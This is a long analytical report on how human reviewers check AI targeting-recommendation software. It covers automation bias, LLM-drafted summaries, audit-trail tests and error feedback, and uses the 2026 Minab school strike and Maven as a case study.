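The Air & Space Forces Association's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* describes a Palantir tool that requires operators to search the area around a proposed target for schools, hospitals and housing. Commanders choose the radius and the data sets, which always include the No Strike List, a global list of certain civilian facilities. The article relies largely on the company's own engineers, but it acknowledges that the list can be out of date. A search may find nothing simply because nobody has added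 a new clinic to the list, so reviewers should be able to see when each list was last updated as well as the search result.

### Questioning the output

Lorries backing up to a warehouse at night could be carrying rockets or groceries. A reviewer who sees only the rocket explanation has to think of the other one herself. Woodcock (2023), in *Decision-Support Systems and Human-Machine Interaction*, reports on a panel where Jurriaan van Diggelen of TNO suggested that software could set out the pros and cons of several options, not just the most probable one. Neil Davison of the ICRC added that people need to test a system and understand its limits before they can challenge its output.

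Testers can find out what would change an output by altering one fact and running the software again. Suppose the warehouse's score falls from 85 to 40 when they remove a single phone from the data. A reviewer who knew this would first check who owns the phone. If she can't rerun the software, someone who can should be available to answer her questions, and testers should count how many answers she gets before she has to decide.

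A list of the software's assumptions would also help. Participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study asked the agent how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. In six of the 12 completed attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only three of the six users noticed, and none of those three worked out the right answer. In a later study by the same team, participants praised a display that listed such assumptions. The warehouse file might state that the software assumed the phone's registered owner was carrying it.

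### Correcting the record

Suppose the warehouse file attributes calls to the tenant, but a reviewer finds that the phone belongs to his cousin. In an exercise, testers can let her correct the error, then check a day later whether the old value remains in the shared database, on the map or in any copy that another headquarters has made. They can then put the same phone in a new file to see whether the software still links it to the tenant.

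A correction can reach the database without changing later recommendations. The software may keep using a stored score until someone recalculates it, and a model trained on the wrong record still reflects the error until someone retrains it. Testers should count corrected records and corrected recommendations separately.

Reviewers can also introduce mistakes. Users of Palantir's software confirm or reject the civilians that AI detects in photographs, video and other material, and later checks can draw on the results. A hurried user who wrongly rejected the detection of a real family could remove that family from those checks. It would be sensible to have a second person confirm any correction that makes an attack more likely, and to keep a record of the value it replaced.

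### Rejecting a target

Refusing a strike doesn't always mean losing the target. The Air & Space Forces Association recounts how Houston Cantwell, now a retired brigadier general, was flying an F-16 over an American convoy in Afghanistan in 2010 when the convoy came under fire from a town. By his account, the rules allowed him to bomb the buildings, but he and his wingman decided not to because of the civilians nearby. A gunship arrived 15 minutes later and destroyed the firing positions with more suitable weapons.

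In a headquarters, an assessor should track the target after a refusal, not just the file. If staff nominate a rejected warehouse again under a new file number and it is approved, a log that tracks file numbers will show one rejection and one unrelated approval. Matching entries by location avoids this. Resubmitting a target with new footage is normal, but resubmitting it with the same evidence may mean that someone is looking for a more willing reviewer. Suppose each reviewer catches 80 percent of wrong recommendations, and staff resubmit every rejected file up to two times, each time to a different reviewer. If the reviewers' misses are independent, all three will refuse a wrong recommendation only 51 percent of the time.

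The share of objections a commander upholds is hard to interpret alone. A commander who upholds nine out of ten may be open to challenge, or the staff may have learned to raise only the most obvious problems. If testers plant errors in the recommendations, they know which objections are right and can count how many of those the commander upholds.

Comparing ranks has a similar problem, because colonels may reject more targets only because they get harder files. To avoid this, testers can give both groups the same seeded errors. If captains and colonels each notice 60 percent, but captains reject 20 percent and colonels 50 percent, the captains probably lack authority rather than skill. Testers should also compare how much work it takes to approve and to refuse, because one-click approval and a ten-minute refusal form discourage refusal even if no superior does.

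### Three confirmations from one database entry

Davison also recommended cross-checking information so that users don't rely solely on the machine. This helps only when the sources are independent, meaning that neither comes from the other and they don't share an origin.

In an invented version of the warehouse file, three items seem to confirm the rockets. The map marks the building as a rocket store, a report from a neighbouring command describes it as a known weapons site, and the summary refers to several sources that agree. The reviewer traces each one back and finds that the map's label came from an entry in the shared database, which the neighbouring command's analyst had also looked up. The several sources in the summary were the map and the report. The entry came from one informant, who saw men unloading long crates in March.

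The difference can be large. Suppose one in ten such warehouses holds rockets, and a report like the informant's is five times as likely when the rockets are there as when they aren't. The odds that a warehouse holds rockets start at 1 to 9. Three independent reports would multiply them by five three times, to 125 to 9, or a probability of 93 percent. A single report raises them only to 5 to 9, or 36 percent.

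Drone footage of the lorries would be a separate observation, but it would be weak evidence if a wholesaler's lorries look the same. Staff can also accidentally create false confirmation if they store an approved recommendation as a confirmed weapons site, because the next file can then cite it as evidence.

Testers can plant a file like this one and ask reviewers how many independent sources it contains. They can also trace the origins of the items in a sample of approved files and count how many files have at least two independent sources. Both tests require software that keeps a link from each item to its origin.

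### Recording a judgement before the verdict

People tend to shift their judgement towards the first answer they see, an effect called anchoring. One remedy is to have reviewers record their own judgement before they see the software's recommendation. For the warehouse, the screen could hide the label and score until the reviewer has written down what the building seems to be used for, how many people are inside and when the newest image was taken. This works best if the files also include buildings the software did not recommend.

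Having reviewers answer before they see the AI's recommendation is a form of cognitive forcing, which means interrupting people so that they think before accepting an answer. *AI Watchdog* (2026), which summarises earlier research, reports that cognitive forcing reduces automation bias more reliably than explanations do in one-off decisions. Swaroop and colleagues' results under time pressure also favour answering first. But *AI Watchdog* also cites a study of 373 people judging the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, in which three forcing methods failed to reduce bias from the AI's recommendations, particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking.

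Committing to an answer first may also make people cling to their own mistakes. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants answered alone, then saw an AI's answer and could revise theirs. Their accuracy rose from 37.0 to 49.8 percent. The researchers had told them that the AI was right about 76 percent of the time, so they would probably have done better by copying it. Nobody saw the AI's answer first, so the experiment can't show whether answering alone made participants reluctant to switch. In targeting, an assessor should count how often reviewers go from a right first view to a wrong decision, and how often they go from a wrong first view to a right decision.

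If the extra step adds four minutes to a 12-minute review, a unit with 1,000 files a day and reviewers busy 70 percent of the time needs 16 posts instead of 12. Using the step on a random fifth of the files would require only 13 posts. This would protect fewer files, but the unit could still measure how often reviewers disagree with the software when they haven't seen its answer.

### Explanations and confidence scores

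When participants saw the AI's explanations in the last stage of the same experiment, their average confidence rose from 3.61 to 3.81, but their accuracy did not improve. An explanation may therefore make a reviewer more confident in her judgment about the warehouse without making her more likely to be right.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found a similar pattern with people checking an AI agent. In their final study, 12 people judged whether the agent's results were correct, using either a standard record of its steps or a new display. The new display linked the evidence to lists of assumptions and requirements, with a green tick beside each one the agent had marked as met. Participants were right 73 percent of the time with the standard record and 77 percent with the new display, a difference too small to mean much with so few people. Those who correctly found an error took an average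 of 271 seconds with the standard record and 230 with the new display, but the confidence interval for the time saved includes zero. When participants accepted a wrong result, they were more confident with the new display, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6, though the confidence interval for that effect only just excludes zero.

The researchers suspect that the green ticks contributed to the false confidence. The display showed a tick whenever the agent had recorded a requirement as met, even if the record was wrong. A targeting file with ticks beside "military use confirmed" and "civilians checked" could have the same effect.

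A process that looks sensible can also reassure people. In an earlier study by the same team, 12 people caught 39 percent of wrong results when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65 percent when they saw requirements and assumptions. Those who missed errors often said the steps had looked reasonable. The displays were used with different tasks, which may explain part of the gap.

Explanations don't always raise confidence. In a fact-checking experiment reported in *Show me the evidence* (2026), people were about equally confident with any type of explanation or none. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) gives identical statistics, so the two publications count as one source. It also reports that people were more confident when the AI stated high certainty, but only by about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale.

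A confidence score could still help a unit decide which files need the most time, if the software is right more often when its score is high. It is less useful for judging a single file. Even if the software is right nine times in ten when it gives a score of 90, the reviewer can't tell from the score whether this warehouse is one of the errors. In an earlier experiment, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy found that scores brought people's trust closer to the AI's reliability but didn't make their decisions more accurate.

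Explanations seem most useful when they make checking easier. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 people in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when verifying the answer took less effort than working it out alone. By that reasoning, a link to the exact frame of drone footage should help a reviewer more than a paragraph about why a building is suspicious.

### When a language model writes the summary

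In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared people checking answers against a source with people checking them against a language model's account of it. Their 162 participants judged 15 answers that an AI had supposedly extracted from articles about threatened animals. On average, 30 percent of the answers were wrong. One group could open the full article, another saw the three most relevant paragraphs, and a third saw a language model's explanation.

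| What people saw | Time per correct judgement | Answers accepted | Catch rate | False rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 46 seconds | 71.5% | 74% | 9% |
| Three paragraphs | 33 seconds | 64.7% | 81% | 16% |
| Model's explanation | 25 seconds | 86.5% | 40% | 2% |

The paper reports the times and acceptance rates. The last two columns are calculated from its averages, assuming that exactly 30 percent of the answers in each group were wrong. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, and d′ works out to about 1.8 to 2.0 for all three. The explanations seem to have increased people's willingness to accept answers more than they reduced their ability to tell right from wrong. As a result, about 21 percent of the answers accepted by the explanation group were wrong, compared with 11 percent for the full article and 9 percent for the paragraphs.

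The model's instructions probably matter. The researchers told it to justify each answer, and a model asked to draft the case for a strike has a similar task. The model sometimes explained why an answer was wrong instead, and the researchers kept those explanations. The participants were members of the public with little at stake, and Irons and colleagues acknowledge that professionals might accept fewer explanations. The researchers excluded most responses from people who hadn't opened the supporting material, so the experiment can't show how often busy reviewers would look at it.

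Giving reviewers arguments for and against a recommendation may help them reject wrong ones. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) had five groups of 25 people judge a language model's answers to science and maths problems that most of them couldn't solve. People accepted 54 percent of wrong answers with no explanation, 58 percent with an argument for the answer, and 47 percent with arguments for and against. The researchers conclude that only the two-sided version improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures don't quite support this, because people who read the model's raw reasoning had the same overall accuracy as those who saw both sides, 60.4 percent. With about 100 judgements of wrong answers in each group, the seven-point difference between two-sided arguments and no explanation could also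 be chance.

People also rated the one-sided explanations the most helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, even though a different model had written them afterwards. Similarly, a summary of the warehouse file might give a convincing account of a score that the software calculated on other grounds.

When a language model writes the summary, reviewers have to check the summary as well as the recommendation. They can catch a false sentence by comparing it with the transcript, but an omission, such as the footage of families, is harder to notice because there is no sentence to check. Testers should plant both false sentences and omissions in summaries while leaving the source material unchanged. They should also give some reviewers the relevant passages instead of a summary and compare the two groups' catch and false rejection rates.

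### The legal argument for outside checks

The duty to do everything feasible to verify a target can be read to mean that a reviewer needs a check the software did not supply, because looking again at the information it already used is not enough. Davison's advice on cross-checking and the ICRC's objection to relying on a single output both lend some support to this reading.

Wolf (2025) explains in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* that software like Lavender, as journalists described it, doesn't observe the fact that makes someone a lawful target. It uses proxies that are more common among fighters, such as frequent changes of phone or address, but a civilian can match all of them. Wolf distinguishes two ways for a reviewer to catch a civilian flagged by mistake. One is a "human plausibility test", in which the reviewer looks at the person and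 some of the data and asks whether the result seems right, but is unlikely to have time to retrace a calculation with many features. The other is to check a feature the software has not used.

Wolf's example of such a feature is the reported check that Lavender's targets were male, which shows how weak an outside check can be. It may not be independent either, because the reviewer might look up the person's sex in the same record that linked him to the phone, and an error there would mislead her too. A source that improves review would usually improve the software as well, and once engineers add it, it no longer provides an outside check. A unit that wants one may have to keep a source out of the software and reserve it for reviewers.

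Wolf argues that the law requires such checks only where they are feasible, meaning that the benefit to civilians outweighs the military disadvantage, such as lost time or missed targets. The benefit depends on how often the software is wrong. Halving its errors would remove 100 mistakes from 1,000 recommendations if 20% are wrong, but only five if 1% are wrong. A force that has never measured the error rate can't show that the military disadvantage of an extra check outweighs its benefit. Wolf therefore treats measuring that rate as a precaution in itself.

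### Whether each reviewer must be able to contest everything

Wolf reports that the Israeli military answers arguments of this kind by saying critics should consider the wider targeting process, in which staff verify targets as they would without AI. In such a process, a commander who can't read an intercept may rely on a linguist who can, and the lawyer doesn't need to know how to interpret infrared images.

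There is legal support for looking at the whole organisation. Wolf quotes a report to the prosecutor of the Yugoslavia tribunal, according to which a commander must set up an effective system for collecting and evaluating intelligence, and this is a duty to organise other people's work. Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, also warns that focusing on the person at the end of the process distracts from earlier stages, such as preparing the data. Making every reviewer repeat every check would be wasteful and, with a fixed number of staff, would leave less time for each check.

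A review split among several people works only if their abilities are connected. Suppose the analyst can open the intercepts but can't refuse the target, the commander can refuse it but sees only the summary, and nobody can find out why the software gave the warehouse a high score. Both can do part of the review, but neither can question the score, and the analyst's doubts matter only if they reach the commander. If the analyst notices 80 percent of wrong identifications and reports 70 percent of those, and the commander acts on 75 percent of the reports, the unit stops 42 percent of the wrong identifications.

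For each type of error, an assessor should ask who can see the evidence, who can stop the strike and how an objection gets from one to the other. After an exercise, the assessor can also ask each reviewer separately which checks they made and which they left to someone else. This can reveal checks that nobody made, for example because the analyst and the lawyer each thought the other had checked the date of the image.

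## Checking the record that links a recommendation to its legal grounds

An audit trail is the stored record of the data, model version, human decisions and legal reasons behind a recommendation. It lets an assessor examine a decision long after the people who made it have moved to other posts. Keeping the record can also help staff catch mistakes before a strike. If the analyst and the lawyer each think the other has checked the date of an image, they can discover the mistake in time only if one of them has to write the date down and sign for it. But staff can fill in every box without thinking about the target, so an assessor has to test the records as well as read them.

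### What to store for each legal question

Reviewers have to answer five legal questions about a target. For each answer, the record must include the evidence with its source and date, the model and version of any software that contributed, who decided and why, and any dissent.

The first question is whether the target is a military objective. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* sets out the definition in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which the United States has not joined but which is widely recognised as customary law. An object must contribute effectively to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying, capturing or neutralising it must offer a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". The record therefore needs to include what the warehouse contributes to military action now and what military advantage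 destroying it would offer now. The entry "rocket store" is not enough, because the rockets may have been moved out in March.

For verification, the record should list each source, where its information came from and when someone last observed the target. The date of a database entry can't replace the date of observation, because someone can save an old claim again under a new date. Reviewers should also record what contrary evidence they looked for and which systems they searched. The record also needs a space for remaining doubt. If reviewers still doubt whether a place normally used by civilians, such as a school, has a military use, the Protocol requires them to presume that it does not.

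The record needs to give expected civilian harm as a range, along with the hours the estimate applies to and the latest observation of people in and around the building. "No civilians seen" means little unless the record also shows how long someone watched. The record also needs the commander's own explanation of what military advantage the strike would bring and why the expected harm isn't excessive in relation to it.

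When staff record precautions, they should include the options they rejected as well as those they chose. Which precautions are feasible depends on the time and resources available, so the record should show, for example, whether a drone was free to take another look. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* points out that attackers must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target isn't a military objective. Staff therefore have to record who can stop the strike and what new information would require them to stop it.

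### A completed record

This invented record covers one version of the warehouse case. Recommendation software, version 4.2, proposed the building at 06:10 on 12 May with a score of 85. The record includes a copy of the data the software used and a summary drafted by a language model, version 2.1. Staff stored this summary separately from their own reasons. Commander E approved the strike at 12:40, for 02:00 the next morning. The approval expires at 04:00.

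| Question | Evidence, source and date | Software | Who decided, when and why | Dissent and reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it a military objective? | Drone footage, 11 May: men carry rocket tubes inside. Intercept, 10 May: a supply officer sends "twelve long ones" to the address | Object detector 3.0 marked the tubes; A watched the footage | Targeting officer A, 09:20. The building supplies a unit that fired on 9 May; destroying it would cut off that unit's rockets | None. A asked both analysts |
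| How did staff verify it? | Subscriber record, 12 May: the phone belongs to the supply officer. Lease, 2 February: the food wholesaler has left | None | Analyst B, 10:05. Footage and intercept are independent. B did not count the database entry, which rests on one informant in March | Analyst C: the wholesaler may still use the north side. B: three nights of footage show no food deliveries |
| What civilian harm do they expect? | Footage, 9 to 11 May: nobody sleeps in the warehouse; five people live in a house 60 metres away | Blast model 6.0 | Weapons specialist D, 11:15. Zero to two civilians killed or injured at 02:00; up to 12 at midday | C: no camera covered the north door. D: agreed; look again before the strike |
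| What advantage do they expect? | Intelligence estimate, 11 May: about 40 rockets, a week's supply | None | Commander E, 12:30. The unit shells a town every evening; a week without rockets outweighs the risk to the house | Legal adviser F: the number of rockets is uncertain. E: 20 would still justify the strike |
| Which precautions are feasible? | Drone free from 01:00; smaller bomb in stock | Weapon-pairing tool 1.8 proposed a larger bomb | E, on F's advice, 12:35. Strike at night with the smaller bomb, film the north door first; the drone crew or E cancels if civilians appear | F: warn the people in the house. E: the unit would move the rockets |

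Analyst C lost the argument about the wholesaler but got the staff to film the north door. A record of only the final reasons would have left out both objections. The record also shows its weak points. An outsider can see that the lease is three months old, and another lawyer might think E should have warned the people in the house.

### Completeness, reconstruction and timing

Completeness is the share of records in which staff have filled in every field. It falls quickly as the number of fields grows. The table has 25 fields if the decision and the reason count separately. If staff fill in each one 98 percent of the time, independently of the others, only 60 percent of the records are complete. An assessor should therefore also report which fields staff leave empty most often. "Not known" should count as an answer, because otherwise staff have a reason to guess, but the assessor should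 report it separately. The assessor also needs to compare the records with the list of strikes. A unit that has complete records for 80 of its 100 strikes and none for the rest has a completeness of 80 percent.

For the reconstruction test, the assessor gives the record to someone with the right clearance who took no part in the decision. The assessor hides the final decision and mixes in targets that the commander refused. The outsider has to state, from the record alone, what the staff believed about the building, which evidence supported each belief, what they decided and why. The assessor compares these answers with what the staff said in separate interviews. If the outsider gets 17 of 20 decisions right, the 95 percent confidence interval for the unit runs from about 64 to 95 percent. A sample of 20 records is therefore too small to show that a system is good, though it can reveal a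 bad one.

This test fails if the record only links to live data. If someone corrects the warehouse entry a week after the strike, the outsider who follows the link will see the corrected entry and won't understand how anyone made the mistake. The record has to contain a copy of what the reviewers saw. The unit also has to keep the version of the model that produced the recommendation if it wants anyone to be able to rerun it.

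The timing test checks whether staff wrote each reason before the commander approved the strike. The legal question is what the commander knew at that point, and a reason written the next day can include things learned from the explosion. The software should timestamp each entry automatically and save later changes without overwriting the original. An assessor can then calculate the share of approvals for which staff wrote every reason beforehand. The order of earlier steps matters too. If an analyst wrote "footage shows rocket tubes" at 09:20 and first opened the footage at 09:40, she copied the reason from somewhere else.

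These tests are proposals, and no published study appears to have tried them on targeting records.

### Template text and machine-drafted justifications

A lawyer with 86 seconds for a file might paste in a stock paragraph stating that several sources confirm a military objective, that the expected harm isn't excessive, and that the force has taken all feasible precautions. The record would pass the completeness and timing tests because the paragraph would fill the legal fields before approval, even though the same text could be used for a bridge, an airfield or a school.

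An assessor can expose generic legal reasons by removing the names and places from ten of them, shuffling them, and asking an outsider to match each one to its target. Random matching gets one right on average, however many records there are. If the outsider does no better than that, the reasons contain nothing specific to their targets.

A language model makes the problem harder to detect because it can cite the lorries, the north door and the distance to the nearest house, so the outsider would match every reason to its target. But if the model writes an equally persuasive justification for any building on the list, a justification is no evidence that the building is a lawful target. Testers can check for this by giving the model pairs of files, one for a rocket store and one for the same building with families sleeping inside. They should count how often it still drafts a case for the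 strike when families are present, and how often it mentions them.

Testers should then check whether the lawyers who sign the drafts catch errors in them. A lawyer who starts from a fluent draft may miss errors, as people did when they read only a model's explanation in the experiment by Irons and colleagues. The record should store the machine's draft and the lawyer's changes separately, so that an assessor can see how many drafts the lawyer signed unchanged. An unchanged draft may be correct, so testers should plant errors in the drafts, as they do in summaries.

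The more detailed accounts of Maven don't confirm reports that it drafts legal justifications for strikes. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list*, a Washington Post story, describes Maven suggesting targets, providing coordinates, ranking targets by importance and helping evaluate strikes afterwards. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, adds that language models such as Claude scan and summarise documents for Maven. Both accounts describe human lawyers examining the targets. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) comes closer to confirming the claim, because it describes Maven speeding up the assessment of how targets fit an operation's objectives. But "objectives" here means military goals, and a target can serve those without being lawful to attack.

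None of this rules out a drafting function that outsiders haven't seen. A lawyer could also get much the same result by pasting one of Maven's summaries into the legal field.

### The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war on Iran, American Tomahawk cruise missiles struck the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab. Most of what is known about the cause comes from unnamed officials, including several who took part in the Pentagon's internal investigation and spoke to the Los Angeles Times.

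The school building had once been part of a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC). Satellite images show that builders walled it off from the base and opened separate entrances about a decade before the strike, although accounts differ by a year or two on when they finished. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. The school also had an online presence for years.

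The US target database, which the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) maintains, still listed the building as part of the base. According to Just Security, officers at Central Command created the strike coordinates from that entry without checking it against current images. One person told the Washington Post that the entry listed the building as a factory, so its exact wording is uncertain. Each entry in the database has a number and an agency responsible for keeping it up to date. A person familiar with the process told the Post that Central Command's intelligence staff or the DIA was probably responsible for this building's entry.

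At least one analyst had noticed the change and recorded it in 2019, but in a digital tool that had no connection to the target database, and the information never reached the commanders. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* adds that staff reviewed the building several times but nobody updated the entry. At least two intelligence databases have never been linked to the official one, which dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual input. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule. The Decoder also cites a New York Times report that the imagery used for the strike was seven years old.

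In late February, the order for an overwhelming first attack left little time to finalise targets. Staff entered the site into Maven with its old label, and Maven recommended it as a target for the first day. The officials told the Los Angeles Times that some people at Central Command expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, but it isn't clear why they expected this. Palantir replied that it isn't responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

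Two other checks might have helped. Specialists in preventing civilian harm had routinely reviewed targets in recent years, though no rule required it. The Pentagon had cut Central Command's team from ten people to one, and no such specialist reviewed the Minab site. US doctrine also provides for target vetting, an optional check of the intelligence behind a target. It is unclear whether anyone carried it out for the school.

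The number of deaths is disputed. The Los Angeles Times gives more than 150, including at least 123 children, while Just Security gives at least 165 children, teachers and parents. The Iranian state broadcaster's *Pentagon delays standard intelligence review into Minab school massacre* (Press TV, 2026) reports 168, and earlier Iranian statements put the total at 175 or more. Human Rights Watch reviewed lists with dozens of names and matched some of them to details on body bags and coffins, but this doesn't establish a total.

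Accounts of the number and timing of the missiles also differ. The Los Angeles Times reports two missiles, and Just Security reports three. According to Just Security, the principal moved pupils to a prayer room after the first strike and called their parents, and the second missile then hit that room. Abdollah Karyanipak, a father who lost two sons, told the Post that he was waiting at the door when a missile hit, and that two more blasts followed within five or ten seconds. By his account, nobody would have had time to reconsider between the blasts. Launch records could show whether anyone had the chance to stop the later missiles.

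### Humans, AI or both

In March, Albergotti reported that former military officials and people familiar with the campaign blamed humans, not AI, for the strike. They argued that analysts had compiled the target list over many years and had missed or failed to record public information about the school. Reviewers would also have looked at the target again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike. Albergotti thinks AI would have been unlikely to make the mistake, since a closer look at the images or a simple internet search could have revealed it.

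In September, officials in the investigation still described an old mistake by people, but said that some staff had also relied too heavily on the AI in Maven. The software turned a false label, apparently created by people, into a recommendation, and staff who expected the software to find stale data had less reason to check for themselves. This would be automation bias, with the machine repeating a human error. How much it contributed remains uncertain because the evidence behind the officials' statements isn't public.

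### The state of the investigation

An early military inquiry found in March that US forces were probably responsible for the strike on a school in Iran. Admiral Cooper of Central Command ordered a fuller investigation, which began the same month. Stewart and Ali (2026), in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, reported demands in July for its publication. By September, officials said the report had been nearly complete for several months.

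In October, advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told some Pentagon staff that they planned to hold the report until after the November midterm elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Officially, the Pentagon said the investigation was still going on. A provision in the House defence bill would give the Pentagon 30 days after completion to send the report to the Armed Services Committee, so the deadline would not start to run while the investigation remained formally open. Congress had not finished the bill by 17 November, according to The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). Five days later, the Pentagon had still given no official cause for the strike, according to 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), a Russian news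 item that relays The Atlantic.

In September, a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, and said that the failure to verify the school "went beyond negligence". The White House dismissed the UN Human Rights Council, to which the mission reports, as having achieved nothing for human rights, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*.

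When only the preliminary findings were known, Just Security wrote that a war crimes conviction was unlikely because nobody in the targeting chain appeared to have known the building was a school. It considered a charge of dereliction of duty under US military law more realistic, if investigators could tie the failure to update the entry to a particular person. A record of who last checked the label, and against which image, would help investigators identify that person.

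### What a better record would have exposed at Minab

The observation date is the field most likely to have exposed the stale entry. If Central Command had required an image less than six months old for every fixed target, the software could have held back the school automatically. Newer images existed. *Amnestys research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026) describes a satellite image from 1 December 2025 that shows the walled-off school with people in front of it. Comparing old and new images for ten minutes per target would take 167 hours for 1,000 first-day targets, or one eight-hour shift for 21 analysts.

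A date rule might still not have been enough. If the imagery used for the strike was seven years old, it was newer than the walls and probably newer than the painted play markings, so someone could have noticed the school in it. The record should therefore also require a sentence on what the image shows about who uses the building. Someone who had looked at a picture of a playground would find it hard to describe the building as "part of the IRGC base."

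A field for contrary evidence could have held the 2019 note if the two systems had shared the target's database number. Without that link, the record could have shown at most that nobody had searched the analyst's tool. The field for civilian harm would have shown that no specialist had assessed the site.

Of the three tests, reconstruction had the best chance of finding the mistake. An outsider asked to trace the label back to its evidence would have found either an old image or nothing. The completeness test might have missed the mistake, because "source: DIA" would have filled the field. The timing test would have missed it too, because an officer can write a sincere reason based on outdated data well before approval. As Just Security notes, a legal review that started from the DIA's label would not have found the error either.

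Any of these tests would have had to take place before the war. Sampling would have been a poor way to save this school, since a random sample of 100 from 1,000 targets has only a one in ten chance of including it. Sampling is better at showing that a list has a general problem. If 1 percent of entries are stale, a sample of 299 has a 95 percent chance of containing at least one. To find every stale entry, the software has to check the dates on the whole list. After the strike, Palantir added a function to Maven that looks for inconsistencies in the intelligence behind a target. A person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that it had already caught some, but nobody has published its catch rate.

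No record could have restored the missing staff or made a commander postpone the attack. Correcting the label would not have removed all danger to the children either, because the base next door was a lawful target. Planners who knew about the school would still have had to decide whether they could strike the base during a school day and, if so, when and with what weapon.

### Time, secrecy and reasons written to fit

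Keeping such records takes time that reviewers could spend on the evidence. If writing adds three minutes to a 12-minute review, a unit needs a quarter more reviewers to handle the same number of files. Software can save some of this time by automatically storing model versions, times and opened documents, so people write only the reasons and objections. If a mobile launcher is about to fire, an officer could dictate two sentences and complete the record afterwards, marking it as late.

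Secrecy limits who can read the records, but an inspector from another command or a cleared member of a legislative committee's staff could serve as the outsider in the reconstruction test. A force could also publish statistics that reveal no targets, such as the share of complete records or the median age of the newest image, though the public would have to trust those figures. Inspectors' access shouldn't depend on the command under inspection. Minab shows why, since members of Congress were still asking for the report more than seven months after the strike.

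The hardest objection to answer is that people write reasons to fit decisions they have already made. A commander may decide at a glance to hit the warehouse, then write a careful justification and approve the strike a minute later, and the timing test would not detect it. Having reviewers write down their view before they see the software's score, and having a different person answer each question, make it harder to invent reasons afterward. Changing a fact in an exercise, as in the tracking tests, can also expose invented reasons. If E cites 40 rockets as the reason for approving the strike, and approves it again when the estimate falls to two, the rockets were probably not the reason.

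A reason written to justify a decision already made can still be useful if it has to include facts that someone else can check. An officer who has made up his mind about a building still has to enter the date of the latest image, and the next reviewer can see that the image is seven years old.

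## Finding out after a strike whether the system was wrong

An officer who approves a strike on the warehouse may see the missile hit it but never learn whether there were rockets inside. Error feedback is information gathered after the decision that shows whether the recommendation was right and reaches the people who can act on it. Reviewers need it to learn from their mistakes, developers need it to correct the software, and assessors need it to compare the errors reviewers miss in tests with those they miss at work.

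### What damage assessment leaves out

After a strike, analysts study images as part of a battle damage assessment, which covers how much the weapon destroyed, whether the target can still function, and whether to strike again. A collapsed roof looks the same whether the building held rockets or grain. The analysts start from the target's label in the file, so they count a precise hit on the wrong building as a success.

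The images can even make a mistake look correct. Airwars, a British group that monitors civilian harm, describes a strike on a vehicle supposedly carrying munitions. Officials first took a second explosion as evidence of munitions, but later thought a propane or gas tank had probably caused it.

Analysts can also miss civilian deaths. In March 2017, a strike in Mosul killed civilians in a building that US and Iraqi forces had watched closely. The forces said they had not realised anyone was sheltering there. According to The Intercept (2020), investigators found the bodies on the lower floors only by visiting the site. The article also cites an unpublished Defense Department study of Afghanistan, in which the first assessments from the air missed civilian casualties in 90 percent of the cases analysed. The study seems to cover cases where ground forces later found victims, so the figure measures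 how often aerial assessments missed victims in places troops could reach, not how often strikes harmed civilians.

### How the dead are counted

On 2 April 2018, US Africa Command, which runs American operations in Somalia, announced that a strike the day before had killed five "terrorists" and no civilians. A year later, it admitted that the dead included a woman and a child (The Intercept, 2019). It had found the error in a review of its strikes, which its commander ordered partly because Amnesty International and Congress kept asking about civilian casualties, according to a press release quoted by Splinter. The Intercept (2023) found that the unit that carried out the strike had mistaken the woman and child for one adult man and never knew how many people it had killed.

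If staff count everyone killed as a fighter unless someone proves otherwise, they will rarely find an error. If the warehouse held grain and the strike killed four workers, recording them as four fighters would make the mistaken recommendation look correct. Experts interviewed in another Intercept article (2020) were concerned that US forces were counting more civilians as combatants.

The New York Times obtained the military's confidential assessments of more than 1,300 reports of civilian casualties, mostly from Iraq and Syria. In one case, a military review found that American forces had bombed a building in Ramadi in November 2015 after mistaking a child for an "unknown heavy object" that a man was dragging into it.

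Most of the assessments involved little investigation. Of the 1,311 in the files, investigators visited the site in one and interviewed people present at the strike in two, according to Consistent Life Network's *Seeing War's Victims* (2022), a blog post summarizing the Times reporting. The unit that carried out a strike often investigated it. The Intercept reports that investigators interviewed civilian witnesses in 21.5 percent of a different set of US investigations. Neither set includes strikes that nobody reported or investigated.

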